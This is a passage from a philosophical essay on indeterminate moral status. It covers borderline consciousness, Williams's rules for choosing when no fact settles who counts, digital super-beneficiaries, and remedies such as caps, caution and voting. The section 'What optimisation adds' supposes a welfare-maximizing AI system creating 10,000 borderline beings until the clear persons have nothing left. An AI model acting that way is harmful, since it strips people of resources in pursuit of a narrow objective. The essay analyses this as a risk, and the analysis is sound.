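The question also arises for the two extreme views. Someone who thinks every electron is conscious must still say which combinations of particles are conscious as a whole, unless they accept that every scattered collection in the universe is. Someone who thinks "consciousness" is a broken concept will probably want a replacement that covers our own experiences but not whatever goes on in a stone, and the replacement will need a boundary too.

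That leaves a sharp boundary or indeterminate cases. Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp boundary on the grounds that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. On one theory, a mental state is conscious if it is widely available to other processes in the brain, such as memory, speech and planning. On another, an animal is conscious if it can learn flexibly enough. Neither theory gives a reason for consciousness to appear at one exact level of availability or flexibility. He finds no evidence that consciousness always depends on a change as abrupt as water freezing when it cools.

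Critics reply that they can't conceive of a borderline experience. Schwitzgebel answers that they are trying to imagine what it is definitely like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything, which is impossible, so their failure proves nothing. He adds that people in 1500 could talk about gold without knowing what determines whether something is gold. This is a good answer, but his case for indeterminacy assumes that consciousness arises from ordinary physical or functional processes, and some of his critics would reject that assumption before accepting indeterminacy.

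He suggests that borderline consciousness might occur in some animals, at some period of fetal development, and when people come round from anaesthesia. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* argues that an AI system could make information available to some of its processes and not others, which would leave it somewhere between conscious and not conscious. The number of beings may also be unsettled. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a mind spread over many bodies, based on a science-fiction novel, that is neither definitely one person nor definitely many. If the 400 borderline beings were like this, we could not be sure there were 400.

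### Choosing when there is no fact to find

Even if there is no fact about who counts, a system still has to choose a policy. Williams explores this problem with a thought experiment about Alpha, a man who cares only about himself. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that it will be unsettled whether Omega, the man who comes out, is Alpha. If Alpha gives up 100 dollars now, Omega will receive thousands. Giving up the money is clearly right if Omega is Alpha and clearly wrong if he isn't.

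If the machine simply had a 50 percent chance of killing Alpha and replacing him with someone else, he could work out the expected value, and with Williams's numbers he should invest. But Alpha already knows everything there is to know. Williams proposes two rules for this situation:

- An action is permissible if at least one sharpening recommends it.
- Alpha should choose at random between the permissible actions, with chances that match the share of sharpenings behind each.

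Williams offers these rules as a model of how somebody could reasonably decide, and doesn't claim to have proved them right. The rules exclude compromise. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive. Excellent but expensive treatment is best if she is alive, and no treatment is best if she is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment might be sensible if we merely didn't know whether she was alive, but it isn't best on any sharpening, so the rules forbid it.

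A compromise in the policy example would be policy C, which gives each clear person 9 and each borderline being 1.2. The scores depend on how many borderline beings count:

| Borderline beings who count | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 900 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,020 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,140 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,380 |

If all 400 are newborns and the only dispute is whether "person" refers to humans or to self-conscious beings, either all of them count or none do. Policy C is then not best on either sharpening, so Williams's rules forbid it. If they are fetuses at many different stages, 100 or 200 of them count on some sharpenings, and C is permissible. So whether the rules allow a compromise depends on why the beings are borderline. This is uncomfortable because C looks equally fair in both cases.

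Choosing at random also causes problems over time. Suppose a broker returns after Alpha has invested and offers him half his money back if he cancels the deal. If Alpha chooses at random each time, with equal chances, he will invest and then cancel a quarter of the time, losing 50 dollars for nothing, whoever Omega is. Williams therefore suggests that each choice should rule out the sharpenings that would have condemned it, so that later choices stay consistent with earlier ones.

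This remedy could be dangerous in an AI system. If the system once chose a policy that only makes sense if borderline beings don't count, perhaps in a minor matter, it would have to keep treating them that way when millions were at stake. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* raises objections to Williams's theory and argues that rationality has no essential requirements that link one time to another. On that view the system could reconsider, but it would need some other protection from brokers.

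It is also unclear what choosing at random would mean for a machine. If Alpha tosses a coin, he does worse than the best option on either sharpening, so Williams's rules forbid the toss, even though the odds are the same as if he made up his own mind arbitrarily. Williams calls this bias towards first-person decisions "both intriguing and puzzling". A program that draws a random number seems to be both tossing a coin and making up its own mind.

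Philosophers haven't agreed on a replacement. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) compares three categories of advice for people whose moral duty is unsettled. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two existing accounts of when an option is worth choosing if its permissibility is unsettled.

### What optimisation adds

So far the population has been fixed, but a powerful system could also create borderline beings. Suppose each new one has a welfare of 2 and reduces the total welfare of the clear persons by 0.1. Creating one raises the total if 2*w* is greater than 0.1, which holds for any weight above 0.05. The same is true of each further one, so a system that maximizes the total has no reason to stop.

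If the clear persons start with the 1,000 units that policy A gives them, the system can make 10,000 new beings before the clear persons have nothing left. At a weight of 0.06, those beings contribute 1,200 units, more than the 1,000 lost, so the system would make all 10,000. That weight was far too small to affect the choice between A and B, where the threshold was 0.375, but it is enough to leave the clear persons with nothing when the system can create new beings.

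The other accounts of vagueness don't prevent this. If there is a sharp but unknown line, a 6 percent chance that the new beings are persons has the same effect. If there are several acceptable lines, it is best to make none of the new beings under the lines that exclude them, and all 10,000 under the lines that include them. Under Williams's rules, the system would then choose at random between leaving the clear persons alone and ruining them.

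The system could also choose what kind of beings to make, and it would favour whichever kind produced the most counted welfare per unit of resources. Given a precise definition of "person", it would look for whatever met that definition using the fewest resources. Beings that were rare and hard to classify when we wrote the definition could come to make up most of the population.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give reasons to think that something like this could happen with AI systems that have welfare. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Software is quick to copy, and digital minds might think thousands of times faster than we do and need far less to live well. In one example, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120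 months of digital life. If a month is equally good for a human and a digital mind, any weight above 1/120, or about 0.8 percent, favours the digital minds.

Some of the routes they describe don't depend on consciousness. If welfare means getting what one wants, somebody could design a mind whose only desire is that a red button be pressed at least once, or that there be at least fourteen stars. They also consider schemes that give every agent's preferences an equal say. These mostly prevent a being from gaining influence by having stronger preferences, but they may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. So the earlier disagreement about whether a thermostat is an agent would affect how much influence people have.

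*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper conflates two ways of outweighing humans. One extraordinary being might have a stronger claim than any human, or many ordinary beings might together have a stronger claim. The distinction matters for the policy example, where no borderline being is worth more than a fifth of a clear person's welfare under policy A. The whole effect comes from the number of borderline beings, so limiting how much any individual counts would not help.

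The argument for making new beings also assumes that it is good to add happy lives to the world. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* notes that people who deny this would have to look at other effects of creating digital minds. A system built on their view might never make the 10,000 beings. But if somebody else made them, the beings could have claims on what the clear persons own.

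### Remedies

We could fix a list in advance of the individuals who count. If the list contains only the 100 clear persons, A always wins. If it contains all 500 beings at full weight, B wins by 1,500 to 1,000. Either way, the system gains nothing by creating more beings. The list has to name individuals, because a list of kinds, such as "all humans and all self-conscious machines", would let anyone add members. But a list of individuals leaves out every child born after it is written. A rule for admitting newcomers would need a criterion of personhood, which would again have to settle the borderline cases. A mistake in the list would also be hard to correct.

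**A cap on total weight.** We could instead cap the combined weight of all borderline beings at, say, 100 persons. In the policy example, each would then count as at most a quarter of a person, B would score at most 900, and A would win. The cap also removes the reason to create beings without limit. At a weight of 0.25, every new being adds 0.5 to the total until there are 400 of them, after which each new one only reduces the weight of the others. The main drawback is that doubling the number of borderline beings would halve the weight of each of the original 400. The cap is also arbitrary, since a cap of 200 persons would allow B to win. And if the beings really are persons, the cap would count 10,000 of them as 100.

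If we are unsure of a being's status, we have reason not to harm it and not to create more like it. We could therefore protect the borderline beings that exist and create more only once their status is clear. This would stop the runaway creation without reducing anyone's weight. The same caution could also justify a minimum for the 400 existing beings. Policy B turns 300 units taken from the clear persons into 800 for the borderline beings. At that rate, giving each borderline being 0.5 units would take 0.75 units from each clear person.

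This seems the best of the three for deciding whether to create a being, because nobody is wronged if a being that might have been a person never exists. It works less well when the beings already exist and their interests conflict with those of clear persons. In a dangerous pregnancy, for example, caution about the fetus may mean risking the woman's life. Caution also requires judging which beings are near the line, and it is vague which ones count as near.

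If no fact settles who counts, a public decision made through a political process may be more legitimate than a designer's private one, and people can revise it later. At present, AI developers decide much of this in documents they write themselves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to consider the welfare of any nonhuman beings whose interests matter morally, but it doesn't settle which beings these are and says that it is uncertain whether Claude is one of them. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, refers to the needs of users and developers and to benefiting all of humanity, which leaves open the status of a fetus or a digital mind.

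Voting has its own border problem, because somebody has to decide who takes part. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that a group can't settle its own membership democratically, since it would need members before it could vote. He concluded that giving a vote to everyone whose interests a decision might affect would include nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question.

In the policy example, if everyone votes for the policy that gives them more, the 100 clear persons all choose A when they vote alone. If the borderline beings vote too, B wins by 400 to 100. If each borderline being has a fraction of a vote, B wins whenever the fraction is above a quarter. Voting therefore still requires a weight for the borderline beings, as the original sum did, though the threshold is lower. Many of these beings, such as fetuses and patients with advanced dementia, could not vote.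 Somebody could speak for them, as two people do for the Whanganui River, but the clear persons would have to decide whether to appoint those representatives and how many votes to give them.
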